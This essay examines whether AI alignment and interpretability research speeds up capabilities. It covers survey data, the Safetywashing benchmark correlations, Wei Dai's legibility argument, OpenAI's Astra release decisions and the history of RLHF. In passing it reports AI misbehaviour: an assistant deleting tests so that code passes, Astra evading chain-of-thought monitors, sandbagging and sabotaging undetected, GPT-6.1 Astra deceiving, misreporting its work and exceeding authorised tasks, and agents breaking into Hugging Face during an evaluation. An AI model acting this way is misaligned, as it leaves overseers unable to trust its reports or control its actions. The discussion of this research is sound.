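# Should researchers withdraw from AI alignment and interpretability work because it also advances AI capabilities?

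## What would withdrawing from safety research mean?

AI safety research aims to prevent artificial intelligence from doing harm. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) describes an academic discipline that ranges from speculative theory about future machines to technical work on present ones, such as making models harder to fool. The field is small. *A layman friendly summary of alignment research* counts about 1,250 safety researchers worldwide in 2025, compared with more than 17,000 people working at the companies that build the most advanced systems. Some of the people most worried about AI think that part of this research does damage because it also helps those companies build stronger systems sooner, and a few conclude that researchers should stop doing it.

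*Capabilities* are what an AI system can do, whatever anyone uses it for. A model that can write working computer programs has that capability whether a hospital or a thief is using it. *Alignment* is research on making AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend. Suppose a programmer asks an AI assistant to get a faulty program to pass its tests, and the assistant deletes the tests. It may well have had the skill to repair the program. Alignment researchers look for ways to make it use that skill as the programmer intended.

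*Interpretability* research examines a trained model's internal workings to learn how it computes its outputs. A modern model runs on billions of numbers set during training, not on rules developers wrote by hand, and nobody can tell just by reading those numbers why the model answers "Paris" when asked for the capital of France. An interpretability researcher tries to find the parts of the model that produce that answer. *Safety research* covers alignment and interpretability, as well as testing for dangerous behaviour.

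*Spillover*, often called a "capabilities externality" in papers, is the advance in capabilities that safety research causes as a by-product. The assistant that no longer deletes tests, for example, is both safer and more useful to the programmer. *Timelines* are estimates of when AI will match or exceed people at most work, a level many writers call artificial general intelligence, or AGI. Someone who expects AGI in 2030 has shorter timelines than someone who expects it in 2050.

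People who fear advanced AI care how fast it is developed because they think something else must happen first, though they disagree about what. In *Request*, Nate Soares (2023) calls it imperative to build AGI eventually, but expects every human to die if companies build it before they understand what they are doing. Soares works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that was among the first to study this risk. In *ASI existential risk*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2025) wants time for laws and institutions. He argues that superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at virtually any cognitive task, would put enormous destructive power within reach of many groups even if every system obeyed its owner.

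Whether alignment research that shortens timelines helps or hurts depends largely on why the world needs more time. If it needs time to solve alignment, the research at least does some of that work. If it needs time for governance, the research can use up that time without helping to solve the main problem. Some people doubt that slowing down helps at all. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* collects several objections, including that faster work may make progress smoother and that safety research probably goes best just before the dangerous systems arrive.

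### Three ways to slow AI down

The October 2023 blog post *I Would Have Solved Alignment, But I Was Worried That Would Advance Timelines* sorts attempts to slow AI by whom they affect. Under *government enforcement*, one or more states regulate or ban some kinds of development. These rules bind everyone under their jurisdiction, including people who think the danger is imaginary. Under *voluntary coordination*, companies such as OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic would agree to pause capabilities work, but the agreement could bind only companies that are already worried. Under *individual withdrawal*, people decide on their own to avoid a job, a topic or a publication for fear of speeding up AI.

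The post then divides individual withdrawal by what the person gives up. Withdrawal from capabilities work has the widest support among people who worry about AI. Soares asks anyone who pushes the frontier directly, and for its own sake, to stop. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger quoted in the post, warns that people who join the industry to help usually end up working on capabilities. Withdrawal from alignment work goes further, because it means giving up research that aims at safety. Withdrawal from AI generally would also mean not investing in AI companies, building applications on their models or even spreading enthusiasm. Mowshowitz considers direct capabilities work and funding it the worst of these activities, applications somewhat less bad, and hype less bad still, because one person's hype rarely changes much.

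The post's author opposes nearly all of this, arguing that it would leave AI to people who see no risk in it. The classification is useful even to readers who disagree, because it separates two positions that are easy to confuse. Someone can campaign for a government ban on frontier development and still think that alignment researchers should continue at full speed until the ban comes. Soares's request also explicitly exempts people who regretfully advance capabilities while doing alignment work. One reader objected that nearly anyone in the industry could claim this exemption. Soares accepted that some people will rationalise capabilities work as alignment, but thought that plenty of others push the frontier openly and that it was still worth asking them to stop.

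### Four degrees of withdrawal from alignment work

Someone who withdraws from alignment work may stop all of it, avoid some topics, do the work without publishing it, or refuse to do it at an AI company. These options can't be neatly ranked by how much someone withdraws. For example, a researcher can turn down every job at OpenAI and still publish results that its engineers can read, while a colleague works inside the company and publishes nothing.

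Hardly anyone calls for a complete stop to safety research. A short 2024 post, *The case for stopping AI safety research*, comes closest. It argues that safety researchers are still solving easy problems, that capabilities developers get the results free, and that the results speed up capabilities. It also argues that current systems fail in obvious and manageable ways, and predicts that once researchers fix those failures, the remaining ones will take forms that people can neither understand nor anticipate. On this view, if researchers stopped fixing today's failures, developers would slow down somewhat and the public would see what goes wrong while the harm is still manageable.

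The argument that repairing visible faults leads to hidden ones is weak. As one reader replied, a system can have both kinds at once, so leaving the visible faults alone does not prevent the hidden ones. The author also asked for less than the title suggests, because the post allows for taking the research in-house under security guarantees instead of stopping it. Another reader objected that the argument seemed to apply only to work such as interpretability, testing and protection against misuse, and not to less popular approaches. The author conceded that a one-minute post could not include that nuance. A third reader proposed a narrower title, about stopping "prosaic" safety research, which studies and improves today's systems. That reader said such research makes up most of the field, so even the narrower demand is a large one.

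Three philosophers have built a more careful argument for the same conclusion, though they stop short of recommending it. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety*, imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk. Chalk will improve her grip, so she will climb further and fall from a greater height, and a bystander who knows this should refuse. Their version for AI has four premises:

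1. A safety failure will occur. (They suggest counting as a failure any event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.)
2. The more powerful people expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse they should expect the world to be.
3. Safety measures raise the expected power of AI at its first failure.
4. Nobody should do what they expect to make things go worse.

On this reasoning, nobody should supply the safety measures, even those that add nothing to capabilities. They would still do harm by postponing the first failure while the systems went on growing.

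Cappelen and colleagues present the argument as a puzzle and tell readers who find the conclusion repugnant to choose a premise to reject. The first premise is the obvious one. If good research can lower the chance that a disaster ever happens, the climber is no longer doomed and the chalk may get her to the top. The philosophers answer that safety would have to come closer to perfection as the possible damage grows, and that it depends on fallible people who write the code and set the rules. These are reasons to expect trouble, but they fall well short of the near certainty needed to justify abandoning the whole field.

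According to a commenter on the 2024 post, MIRI stopped funding technical research to concentrate on advocacy because its leaders judged that the research could not produce results in time. This reported reason is unrelated to spillover, so MIRI's withdrawal is not evidence that researchers who continue the work do harm.

Most critics ask for less than a full withdrawal. Justin Shovelain and Elliot Mckernon of Convergence Analysis, quoted in *I Would Have Solved Alignment, But I Was Worried*, advise interpretability researchers to consider topics with no application to capabilities, or at least less risky topics within interpretability. They say researchers who are confident that their work does more good than harm can continue, but should watch for ways it could make models more capable and think about whom they tell. A commenter on *The case for stopping AI safety research* would instead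 work on problems that will appear only in more powerful systems, because the solutions have less commercial value today. The difficulty, which someone raised immediately, is how to study such problems before the systems exist.

Others favor doing the research but withholding the results. Soares still supports interpretability research, but he encourages researchers to keep their findings private if they could significantly advance the capabilities frontier. MIRI decided in 2018 to withhold most of its results by default. One reader of the 2023 post described a rule for his own ideas. If an idea is correct and people will have to discover it on the way to AGI, he waits for someone else to publish it and then discusses it freely. He loses little by waiting, but the rule doesn't help with an idea that alignment researchers need now and that nobody else is about to find.

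Refusing to work at AI companies is a different sort of withdrawal, because the research can continue elsewhere. Nielsen is the clearest advocate. He believes that many people working on alignment at OpenAI and Anthropic have made human extinction, or something similarly bad, more likely, though he desperately hopes he is wrong. He argues that alignment makes AI systems acceptable to customers and governments, which makes their commercial development easier. After readers took him to mean that nobody should align AI, he added a postscript denying this and saying that people have mistaken alignment, a subsidiary goal, for the goal of keeping humanity safe. He proposes judging a piece of work by whether it makes AI companies more central and powerful or builds capacity elsewhere in society, especially in governance and defence.

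Not all campaigners for a pause want safety research stopped. PauseAI US, which lobbies for an international treaty to halt frontier development, told volunteers at its 2026 conference that it does not work with the AI companies and that it "cautiously" supports some technical safety work. *Reflections on PauseCon 2026*, written by a volunteer there who also works with MIRI, gives the reasoning as he understood it. Some research called safety research is really capabilities work, and some depends so heavily on the companies for computing power and access to models that they could capture it. The volunteer himself is more supportive. He favors many forms of alignment research, expects much of interpretability to advance capabilities very little or not at all, and thinks interpretability is probably worthwhile even where it helps someone train a smarter model. He does not support attempts to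 automate AI research, which he thinks advance capabilities a great deal and alignment only a little.

### What alignment researchers told AE Studio

Posts and comments show which positions exist, but not how many people hold them. The best evidence on numbers comes from *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* (AE Studio, 2024), which was published in early 2024 and reports the answers of about 125 alignment researchers. AE Studio, a company with its own alignment programme, asked respondents to rate statements on a five-point scale from strong disagreement to strong agreement, and then to predict how the alignment community as a whole would answer.

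Respondents generally disagreed that researchers should avoid alignment work that might advance capabilities, even though more than 60% supported pausing or dramatically slowing AI development. They also generally disagreed that advancing capabilities and doing alignment research are mutually exclusive goals. But they expected the community to lean toward agreeing with both claims. So a researcher who holds back for fear of colleagues' disapproval may be deferring to an opinion that most of them do not hold.

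AE Studio suggests this is because researchers think capabilities are advancing too fast for alignment work to add much to them. This is a guess, and the company called for a more precise follow-up. Respondents could equally have believed that alignment work advances capabilities substantially but that the safety benefits are worth it. The statement about avoiding such research is also very strong, since almost any useful research has *some* probability of advancing capabilities. A person could reject it and still avoid risky topics, keep results private or refuse a job at Anthropic.

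The sample has limits too. AE Studio recruited almost entirely through posts on two internet forums, LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, and promised to donate $40 to charity for each eligible respondent. Most of the researchers were under 30, and only about 40% had been in the field for two years or more, though 18% led or helped to lead an alignment organisation, and the respondents included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. More seriously for this question, the survey was for working alignment researchers, so it missed anyone who had already left the field, or never entered it, for fear of spillover.

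A newer poll does not show whether opinion has moved since, because none of its reported findings concerns spillover. Compassion Aligned Machine Learning (2026), in *What is the alignment community thinking*, put 14 statements to a panel of 14 researchers and 15 statements to readers of the Effective Altruism Forum, who cast 1,444 votes. The finding closest to spillover is that 84% of the forum voters agreed that deceptive AI systems will be able to hide unwanted behaviour from interpretability tools, while the panel was almost evenly split. These answers bear on how much interpretability can improve safety, but not on how much it advances capabilities.

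## How can safety research speed up AI?

Safety research can speed up AI in four ways. A method invented for safety may also improve a model's performance. An insight into how models work may suggest a better design. Safety research may fix a fault that was keeping a system off the market. It can also bring AI companies staff, investment and public trust, which help them grow. A researcher who wants to prevent one of these effects may have to do something quite different to prevent another, though people often treat all four as the same.

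### The four channels

Teaching a model what people want is the simplest example of a method that improves both safety and capabilities. Developers show people several answers, ask which they prefer, and train the model to produce more like the preferred ones. People prefer competent answers, so this training, which some researchers describe as teaching human values, also makes a model better at summarising reports and writing programs, as Hendrycks and Mazeika point out in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022). Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best-known method of this kind and the most disputed. Capabilities work can also improve safety. Pretraining, in which a model learns from a large body of data before it learns any particular task, makes models more accurate and harder to fool.

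Interpretability is the usual example of the insight channel. The blog post *Deconfusing "Capabilities vs. Alignment"* distinguishes small improvements to existing designs from the discovery of new ones. Its author, who claims no expertise, expects interpretability to contribute little to small improvements, because engineers adjust and retest models faster than current interpretability tools can keep up with. The post notes, however, that software for plotting a training run as it happens does shorten that cycle. The author is less sure about new designs, and imagines an interpretability team publishing a result that hints at better performance. In this scenario, the rest of the field, which had thought of interpretability as an academic curiosity, takes it up and finds it more productive than trial and error. Even then, the net effect would be hard to judge, because those researchers would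 otherwise have been improving models some other way. The relevant evidence would be new designs inspired by interpretability.

The release channel doesn't require any gain in skill. If a household robot cleans well but occasionally injures a child, nobody can sell it. An engineer who stops the injuries makes the robot sellable without improving its cleaning. Nielsen's complaint that alignment makes AI acceptable to customers and governments relies on this mechanism, and companies do advertise alignment. In *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch page for its flagship model, OpenAI called Astra "the world's most intelligent and aligned model" and told customers they could delegate tasks to it with more confidence. OpenAI supported this selling point with a safety test of whether a model would exceed its permissions when facing a very hard or impossible task. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so 48%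 of the time when OpenAI ran it without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did.

The growth channel is the least direct, but one reader of the *Deconfusing* post worried about it more than about any technical leak. In their account, people see promising work, put money into AI and found companies, and the competition then pushes everyone to look for more capability. Safety work can also lend a company respectability it hasn't earned. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) describes companies presenting ordinary capability gains as safety progress, especially when the public or regulators are watching. I know of no good way to measure any of this, and investors and recruits have plenty of other reasons to back or join a successful company.

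The forms of withdrawal that critics propose block different ways that safety research can speed up AI. Keeping a finding private stops outsiders from building on it, but the company that employs the researcher can still use it to ship its next model. Turning down a job at an AI company mainly keeps the company from using a respected researcher's name to grow.

### Measuring the side effect

Hendrycks and Mazeika offer a test for capabilities externalities, their name for spillover into a model's general capabilities. In their usage, general capabilities include accuracy on typical tasks, reasoning, and making a series of decisions in typical environments.

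They compare an original model with two new versions that both score better on some measure of safety. The first has the same general capabilities as the original, so it is a clear improvement. The second is also more capable, which makes it harder to judge, because a more intelligent system can avoid more accidents but can also do more damage if someone misuses it or loses control of it.

Hendrycks and Mazeika ask researchers to measure how far a method advances its safety goal, such as noticing when an input is unlike anything in the training data (anomaly detection), and whether people could use the method to raise general capabilities. For the second measurement, they suggest stand-ins such as scores on Atari games or accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition. The safety gain has to be compared with what would have happened anyway. Image models get better at anomaly detection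 as they get more accurate, so a method that only moves a model along that trend achieves no more than ordinary capabilities work would have. Some anomaly detection methods beat the trend, with little effect on accuracy.

One proposed standard is that safety research should improve the ratio of safety to capabilities. A stricter one, for more cautious researchers, is that it should have almost no effect on capabilities. The two can give different answers. Suppose a method raises a safety score by 20% and a capability score by 10%. The ratio has improved, but if the added capability brings a dangerous system closer, the total risk may have gone up. It's also unclear what it would mean to divide an anomaly detection score by an Atari score. The stricter standard is much easier to apply, although it rules out more work.

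Hendrycks and Mazeika divide truthfulness into accuracy, calibration and honesty. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, gets 70 right, and gives each answer a confidence of 90%. A developer who teaches it more facts, so that it gets 85 right, improves its accuracy, which is plainly a capability. The developer could instead leave its knowledge unchanged and train it to give a confidence of 70%. This improves its calibration, because its confidence then matches its success rate. A model is honest if its answers match what it internally represents as true, even if the user would like to hear something else and even if the model is mistaken. Hendrycks and Mazeika conclude that a researcher who wants a clear gain in safety should work on calibration and honesty.

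This advice is good but incomplete, because the capabilities test measures what a model can do, not whether anyone will release or buy it. A hospital would pay more for a model that refers the right cases to a doctor, so better calibration can pass the test and still speed up sales.

Hendrycks and Mazeika did consider a related objection, that safety work creates a false sense of security and leads companies to deploy models earlier. They replied that many companies had no credible safety effort, some lacking even a safety research team, and that the field should guard against the problem in future. That was a fair answer in 2022, but it is less reassuring now that OpenAI uses a model's alignment to sell it. Another of their answers has held up better. Some people say they must advance capabilities in order to study the safety of stronger systems. Hendrycks and Mazeika reply that plenty of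 neglected safety problems can be studied already, and that safety researchers can wait for others to build the stronger systems.

### When a safety score is really a capability score

Two years later, Hendrycks, Mazeika and ten colleagues checked how well existing safety tests separate safety from capabilities. In *Safetywashing*, they collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, which are standard tests of subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They rescaled the scores so that each benchmark had the same average and spread. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of scores that differed most between models. That sum is a model's capabilities score, and it captured 70.8% of the variation in the chat models' results. A very small Qwen model scored −7.56, and the much larger Mixtral 8x22B scored 4.85.

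Next they gave the same models a range of safety benchmarks and asked whether the more capable models came out as safer. They used Spearman's correlation, which compares two rankings: 100% means the same order, 0% no relation, and −100% the reverse order. They arranged every benchmark so that a higher score meant a safer model. For comparison, the capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 67.5% on average, and Ren and colleagues treated anything under 40% as low. These are some of their results for chat models:

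| What the test measures | Test | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---:|
| Answers that people prefer | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
| Answers that people prefer | Chatbot Arena | 62.1% |
| Knowledge of everyday ethics | ETHICS | 82.2% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| Expert science questions, used in research on supervising stronger AI | GPQA | 77.7% |
| Confidence compared with outcomes | Brier score | 95.5% |
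| Calibration alone | RMS calibration error | 20.1% |
| Equal treatment in decisions | Discrim-Eval | 33.2% |
| Resisting human-written tricks to get round refusals | Human Jailbreaks | −31.4% |
| Decent behaviour in text adventure games | MACHIAVELLI | −49.9% |
| Not repeating the user's preferred answer | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
| Lacking knowledge relevant to biological weapons | WMDP | −87.5% |

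Scores on around half of the safety benchmarks in the study largely tracked capability. More capable models knew more about ethics but did not behave better in the games, and they more often told users what they wanted to hear. The TruthfulQA result supports the earlier warning that "truthfulness" often just means accuracy.

The two calibration results look contradictory because the Brier score also depends on accuracy. It adds the squared gap between a model's confidence and its success rate, *p*, to a second term, *p*(1 − *p*). Suppose one model is right 70% of the time but has 90% confidence, while another is right 95% of the time but has 75% confidence. The gap is 20 points for both, but the first has a Brier score of 0.04 + 0.21 = 0.25, and the second has 0.04 + 0.0475, or about 0.09. Lower scores are better, so the second model looks far better calibrated when it is only more accurate.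 The RMS error is better for comparing the calibration of different models because it leaves out the second term.

These correlations show that more capable models tend to score higher on certain safety tests, but not that safety research made any model more capable, which is the claim that matters for withdrawal. A researcher could improve a fixed model's ETHICS score and leave everything else unchanged. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that holding the model fixed can solve the problem, but say that later researchers tend to drop such norms once a benchmark becomes popular. Their results are more useful for choosing research topics. If larger models will overcome a weakness anyway, safety researchers may do better to study one that will persist or get worse.

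The correlations also describe models from 2024 and earlier, and the paper predicted that they would change with new training methods. OpenAI's September 2026 reports show mixed results for a single model. *Path to Astra* (2026) says that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a test of tricks for obtaining forbidden cyber assistance, up from 59% for the less capable GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had trained Astra specifically to resist these tricks. But *Safety overview* (2026) says that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol. Comparing one model with its predecessor can't replicate a study of 26 models, but it is a reason not to assume that the 2024 correlations still hold.

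### Does solving the visible problems bring release forward?

Even research that adds nothing to capabilities can shorten the time before a dangerous system is in use. Wei Dai (2025), in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, gives the clearest version of this argument. Dai, a long-standing contributor to LessWrong, calls a problem legible if company leaders and officials can see and understand it. An illegible problem is obscure, hard to grasp, or in a blind spot that most people share. His argument runs as follows:

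1. Leaders are unlikely to release an AI, or to allow its release, while a legible problem appears unsolved.
2. They may well release it with an illegible problem unsolved, because they don't recognise the problem.
3. Solving the legible problems therefore brings the release forward.
4. An earlier release leaves less time to solve the illegible problems.

Suppose the legible problems would delay an AI system's release until 2032, and the illegible ones would take until 2034 to solve. The system would then be in use for two years with its illegible problems unsolved. If extra researchers solve the legible problems by 2030, it would be in use for four years in that state. Dai concludes that work on highly legible problems has low or even negative expected value, much like capabilities work. He would rather people made illegible problems legible, which he considers almost as good as solving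 them.

The example depends on the order of events. If researchers would solve the illegible problems by 2029, an earlier release in 2030 does no harm in this respect. And when several legible problems block a release, the date depends on when the last one is solved, so speeding up work on the others doesn't change it. A researcher would need to know in advance which problem will be solved last, which is hard to predict.

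Dai also concludes that once someone makes a hidden problem visible, further work on it can go from helpful to harmful, and that person should consider moving on. One reader objected that problems become visible gradually, and that working on a partly visible one is a good way to make people notice it.

His examples of legible problems include a chatbot that helps with bioweapons or openly wishes for human extinction. He left examples of illegible problems out of the original post because he expected most readers to dismiss them or not to understand them, though he later published a list of problems he had tried to bring to people's attention. His reason is sensible, but the argument is hard to check, because readers who don't know what the remaining problems are can't compare the harm from an earlier release with the value of a fix.

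Several readers disputed the first step. One noted that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with Elon Musk's company xAI about a week after its chatbot Grok had called itself "MechaHitler". Another expected competitive pressure to make companies release a system even if someone clearly demonstrated a 20% chance of catastrophic safety problems. Dai answered that his argument still works if "legible" problems are defined as those actually likely to block release. This keeps the argument valid but limits it to fewer problems. If a company would release its model despite a known fault, fixing the fault does not bring the release forward, so the argument gives no reason to leave it unfixed.

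Dai's post was prompted by his unease when Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, joined Anthropic to work on alignment. A reader replied that Carlsmith would be working on the model spec, the document that sets out how a company wants its model to behave, and that Anthropic was extremely unlikely to delay a model because its spec was mediocre. Without Carlsmith, the reader argued, the spec would be worse and dangerous AI would arrive just as soon. The reader also thought that the best time to work on a problem may be when it has become visible, because researchers can then produce the failure in experiments and test remedies.

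Dai expected the alignment researcher Paul Christiano to reply that people sometimes have to solve a visible problem to gain the knowledge they need for a hidden one. Dai would respond by asking how strong that dependence is, and whether still less visible problems might be safer to work on. Another reply is that an AI can do harm before anyone releases it. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cyber evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Alignment work that prevents such a break-in is valuable even if it also brings a product launch forward.

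Dai's mechanism resembles offsetting behaviour, in which drivers cancel out the protection of a seat belt by taking more risks. But Dai is describing one decision by a company's leaders, so researchers can examine what delayed actual releases.

### What held up Astra

OpenAI's decisions in 2026 fit parts of Dai's argument and count against others. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the company said on 7 August that it could not rule out that Astra had "critical" cyber capabilities. It said it would expand safety testing and pause internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements. This may have been the first time a leading AI company publicly slowed a model's release because of cyber concerns, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026).

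On 1 September OpenAI confirmed the rating. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI had by then spent several weeks strengthening its protections, and said that "based on that work" it considered the model safe enough to release. It began the release two days later, limiting the most advanced cyber features to a small group of testers at first, and planned to widen access for defensive work later.

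Testing delayed Astra's release by uncovering a danger, and safeguards then allowed the release to go ahead. If OpenAI had run the tests but found no safeguards, it would presumably have held Astra back for longer, as Dai's argument implies. If it had done neither, Astra would probably have come out sooner and with fewer protections. Critics who count only the safeguards will therefore overstate how much safety research speeds up AI.

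OpenAI also released Astra with a safety problem that it understood and described publicly. Developers monitor a model partly by reading the reasoning it writes out while it works. Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling this text and less likely to include incriminating information in it. When researchers told it to evade their monitors, it could deliberately underperform on tests without being detected, and it sometimes carried out sabotage tasks undetected. In its defence, OpenAI said that these findings came largely from tests in which people had told Astra to evade monitoring. In a simulation using more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. The decision to release Astra may have been reasonable, but a visible and unsolved safety problem did not prevent it, so Dai's first step fails as a general rule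 about legible problems.

Alignment problems can keep a more capable model off the market, as happened with GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI had planned to launch it in October but shelved it in late September. In internal tests, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes misreported what it had done, as Rai reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (2026). It also went beyond the tasks that users had authorised without checking back. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, described a trade-off. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the model had become more persistent at difficult tasks, and OpenAI was struggling to preserve that persistence while keeping the model within its limits.

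The delay was short, between two and a half and seven weeks from the planned October launch. OpenAI planned to reuse the same base model, find the cause of the problem and train later versions to behave correctly, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*. It released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, nearly two months after scrapping the earlier version, as Bloomberg reported in *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). If GPT-6.2 does use the same base model, this is a fairly pure example of the release channel, because alignment training turned a model the company would not sell into one it would. The release could matter for timelines because GPT-6.2 Astra is OpenAI's first public system with a "high" rating for its ability to speed up the development of new AI, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила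 флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026), a report on a Russian-language technology site.

The Astra decisions support the claim that some alignment failures block a release and that fixing them allows the release to go ahead. They do not show that people would have used a longer delay to find unnoticed failures. Release dates also can't show whether the release left a serious hidden problem unsolved.

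### Do careful companies fall behind?

Dai worries that safety research lets companies move faster. An argument from April 2026 is based on the opposite effect, that safeguards slow down the companies that adopt them. Without regulation, cautious companies adopt new safeguards and reckless ones don't. The reckless companies' small lead then grows, because more capable systems attract more investment and help their owners build the next system. Strong safety research combined with weak government would eventually leave the most dangerous people far ahead, and the world might be worse off than if researchers had found fewer safeguards to recommend.

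The argument assumes that safeguards are a burden on AI companies, and many are. They use computing power, and a failed test can mean weeks of retraining. Caution can also lose a company customers. The argument's example is Anthropic, which the US government had designated a supply-chain risk after a dispute with the Defense Department, excluding its products from work by federal contractors. But the person making the argument considers this premise the weakest, and it is hard to reconcile with the release channel. If customers want a model that stays within its instructions, a company that provides one gains sales. The premise is more plausible for safeguards that customers never notice, or that irritate them. For example, OpenAI warned that Astra's monitoring might interrupt legitimate work, including tasks unrelated to cybersecurity.

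Researchers can also make safety features cheaper. Hendrycks and Mazeika count this among the most useful things researchers can do, because the people who design later systems will weigh costs against benefits. If a safeguard costs almost nothing, reckless companies have less reason to refuse it and cautious companies are at less of a disadvantage for using it. So the argument counts most against research that keeps adding expensive requirements, and hardly at all against research that makes existing ones cheap.

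The claim that companies will adopt safeguards unevenly is more plausible. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused some of its work on models in August 2026, days after Anthropic insisted that its own safety measures were strong enough for it to continue. But the episode also shows how hard it is to sort companies into two fixed groups, because the argument treats Anthropic as the cautious company that is at a disadvantage because of its principles, and OpenAI was the one that paused. A pause may also reflect a more dangerous model or a worse accident, and OpenAI had an accident shortly before it paused.

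The pause didn't put OpenAI visibly behind, either. In November the company said that GPT-6.2 Astra beat Anthropic's most powerful Fable model on a benchmark of multistep professional work, at a fraction of the cost, according to Bloomberg. This is one benchmark result, reported by OpenAI itself after a few months, and a lasting handicap could take longer to appear. Still, the argument depends on a lead that compounds, and its author concedes that the top companies have had similar capabilities so far despite their differences on safety.

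The remaining premise, that reckless companies are more likely to cause a catastrophe, is plausible almost by definition, since they test less and give their own models more freedom before they have good evidence of alignment. But accepting every premise is no reason to stop safety research altogether. The harm arises because some companies can decline to use safeguards, and a regulator could require every company to use them. The April argument therefore ends with a call for more spending on advocacy and policy, preferably without cutting research budgets. Regulators would also need researchers to tell them which safeguards to require.

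## Did training on human feedback speed up AI?

Training on human feedback probably sped up AI, but estimates of how much range from a few days to nearly four months. Alignment researchers developed the method, RLHF, and OpenAI then used it to train ChatGPT, whose success set off a rush of investment. People who think safety research does harm cite this case more than any other.

### How RLHF works

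Pretraining teaches a language model to continue text. If someone types a question, the model may answer it, or it may write five more questions, because web pages contain lists of questions too. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe how OpenAI turned its model GPT-3 into InstructGPT, which answers:

1. People write good answers to sample requests, and developers train the model to imitate them. This step alone is supervised fine-tuning.
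2. The model writes several answers to each request, and people rank them. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict the rankings.
3. The language model answers new requests and the reward model scores the answers. A reinforcement learning algorithm then adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

The reward model gives each answer a score, *r*. Its training assumes that the chance of a person preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between the two scores:

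P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*A − *r*B))

If two answers have equal scores, the predicted chance that a person prefers either one is 50%. A one-point lead raises the chance for the higher-scoring answer to 73%, and a three-point lead raises it to 95%. Developers adjust the reward model until its predictions best fit the rankings. The people doing the ranking only have to say which of two answers is better, not how good each one is.

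The reward model is an imperfect copy of human judgement, so a language model can learn to write answers that score well but that people would dislike. To limit this, OpenAI subtracted a penalty of β × log(new probability / old probability) from the score. The old probability is how likely the model was to give that answer after step one. An answer that has become ten times more likely needs a noticeably higher score to offset the penalty, and developers set how much higher by choosing β.

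Much of the dispute about RLHF's effect on timelines concerns step three. A developer could stop after step one and still have a usable assistant.

### Why safety researchers built it

The method began with simulated robots and Atari games. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues addressed the difficulty of telling a machine what to do. Nobody knows how to write a formula that rewards a robot for cleaning a table properly, and a rough formula often produces behaviour that scores well but isn't what anyone wanted. They connected this problem to concerns that AI systems would pursue goals different from ours.

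To solve this, they had contractors watch pairs of one- to two-second clips and pick the better one. The system learned a reward from these choices and trained on that reward. Contractors needed between 30 minutes and five hours per task, and judged less than 1% of what the system did. With about an hour of feedback, the researchers taught a simulated robot to do a backflip, which is easy to recognise but hard to define.

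Safety was one motive for the work, but the paper's introduction also points out that reinforcement learning had mostly succeeded where the goal was easy to specify, and that removing this limit would greatly expand the technique's impact. Readers in 2017 could therefore have predicted some spillover into capabilities.

Paul Christiano, the paper's first author, explained his reasons for the work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (January 2023). He had expected simple RLHF to fail in harder cases, such as when people can't tell whether an answer is good, or when a system behaves well only until it can get away with behaving badly. He wanted to work on remedies, including having AI systems help the human judges. But most machine learning researchers he talked to before 2017 thought training on expensive human judgements was impractical, so they weren't interested in improving it.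 He built simple RLHF partly to change their minds.

The move to language models took longer than Christiano planned. A prototype in mid-2017 was not promising enough to scale up. Geoffrey Irving, who joined OpenAI that year, started a larger team in 2018 and finished its first RLHF project on language models in 2019. Irving later left for DeepMind, and Christiano took over the team, which refined the method until it seemed ready for products. Ryan Lowe then led the effort to use it in products. Christiano left at the start of 2021 to return to theory.

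### What the InstructGPT experiment found

OpenAI presented InstructGPT as alignment research, meant to make language models more helpful and truthful while reducing harm and bias. The company hired about 40 contractors and used roughly 13,000 requests for the example answers, 33,000 for the rankings and 31,000 for the reinforcement learning. Most of the requests came from its own customers. Contractors ranked four to nine answers at a time, which is efficient because one ranking of nine answers yields 36 comparisons.

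Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT models of three sizes, with 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts during training). They asked contractors to compare the models' responses with GPT-3's on requests from customers whose data they had not used in training. Contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT to GPT-3, which is the same size, 85% of the time. They still preferred it 71% of the time when the researchers gave GPT-3 a carefully chosen prompt with examples. They even preferred the smallest InstructGPT to the full-sized GPT-3, which has over 100 times as many parameters. Other contractors, who had produced none of the training data, had similar preferences.

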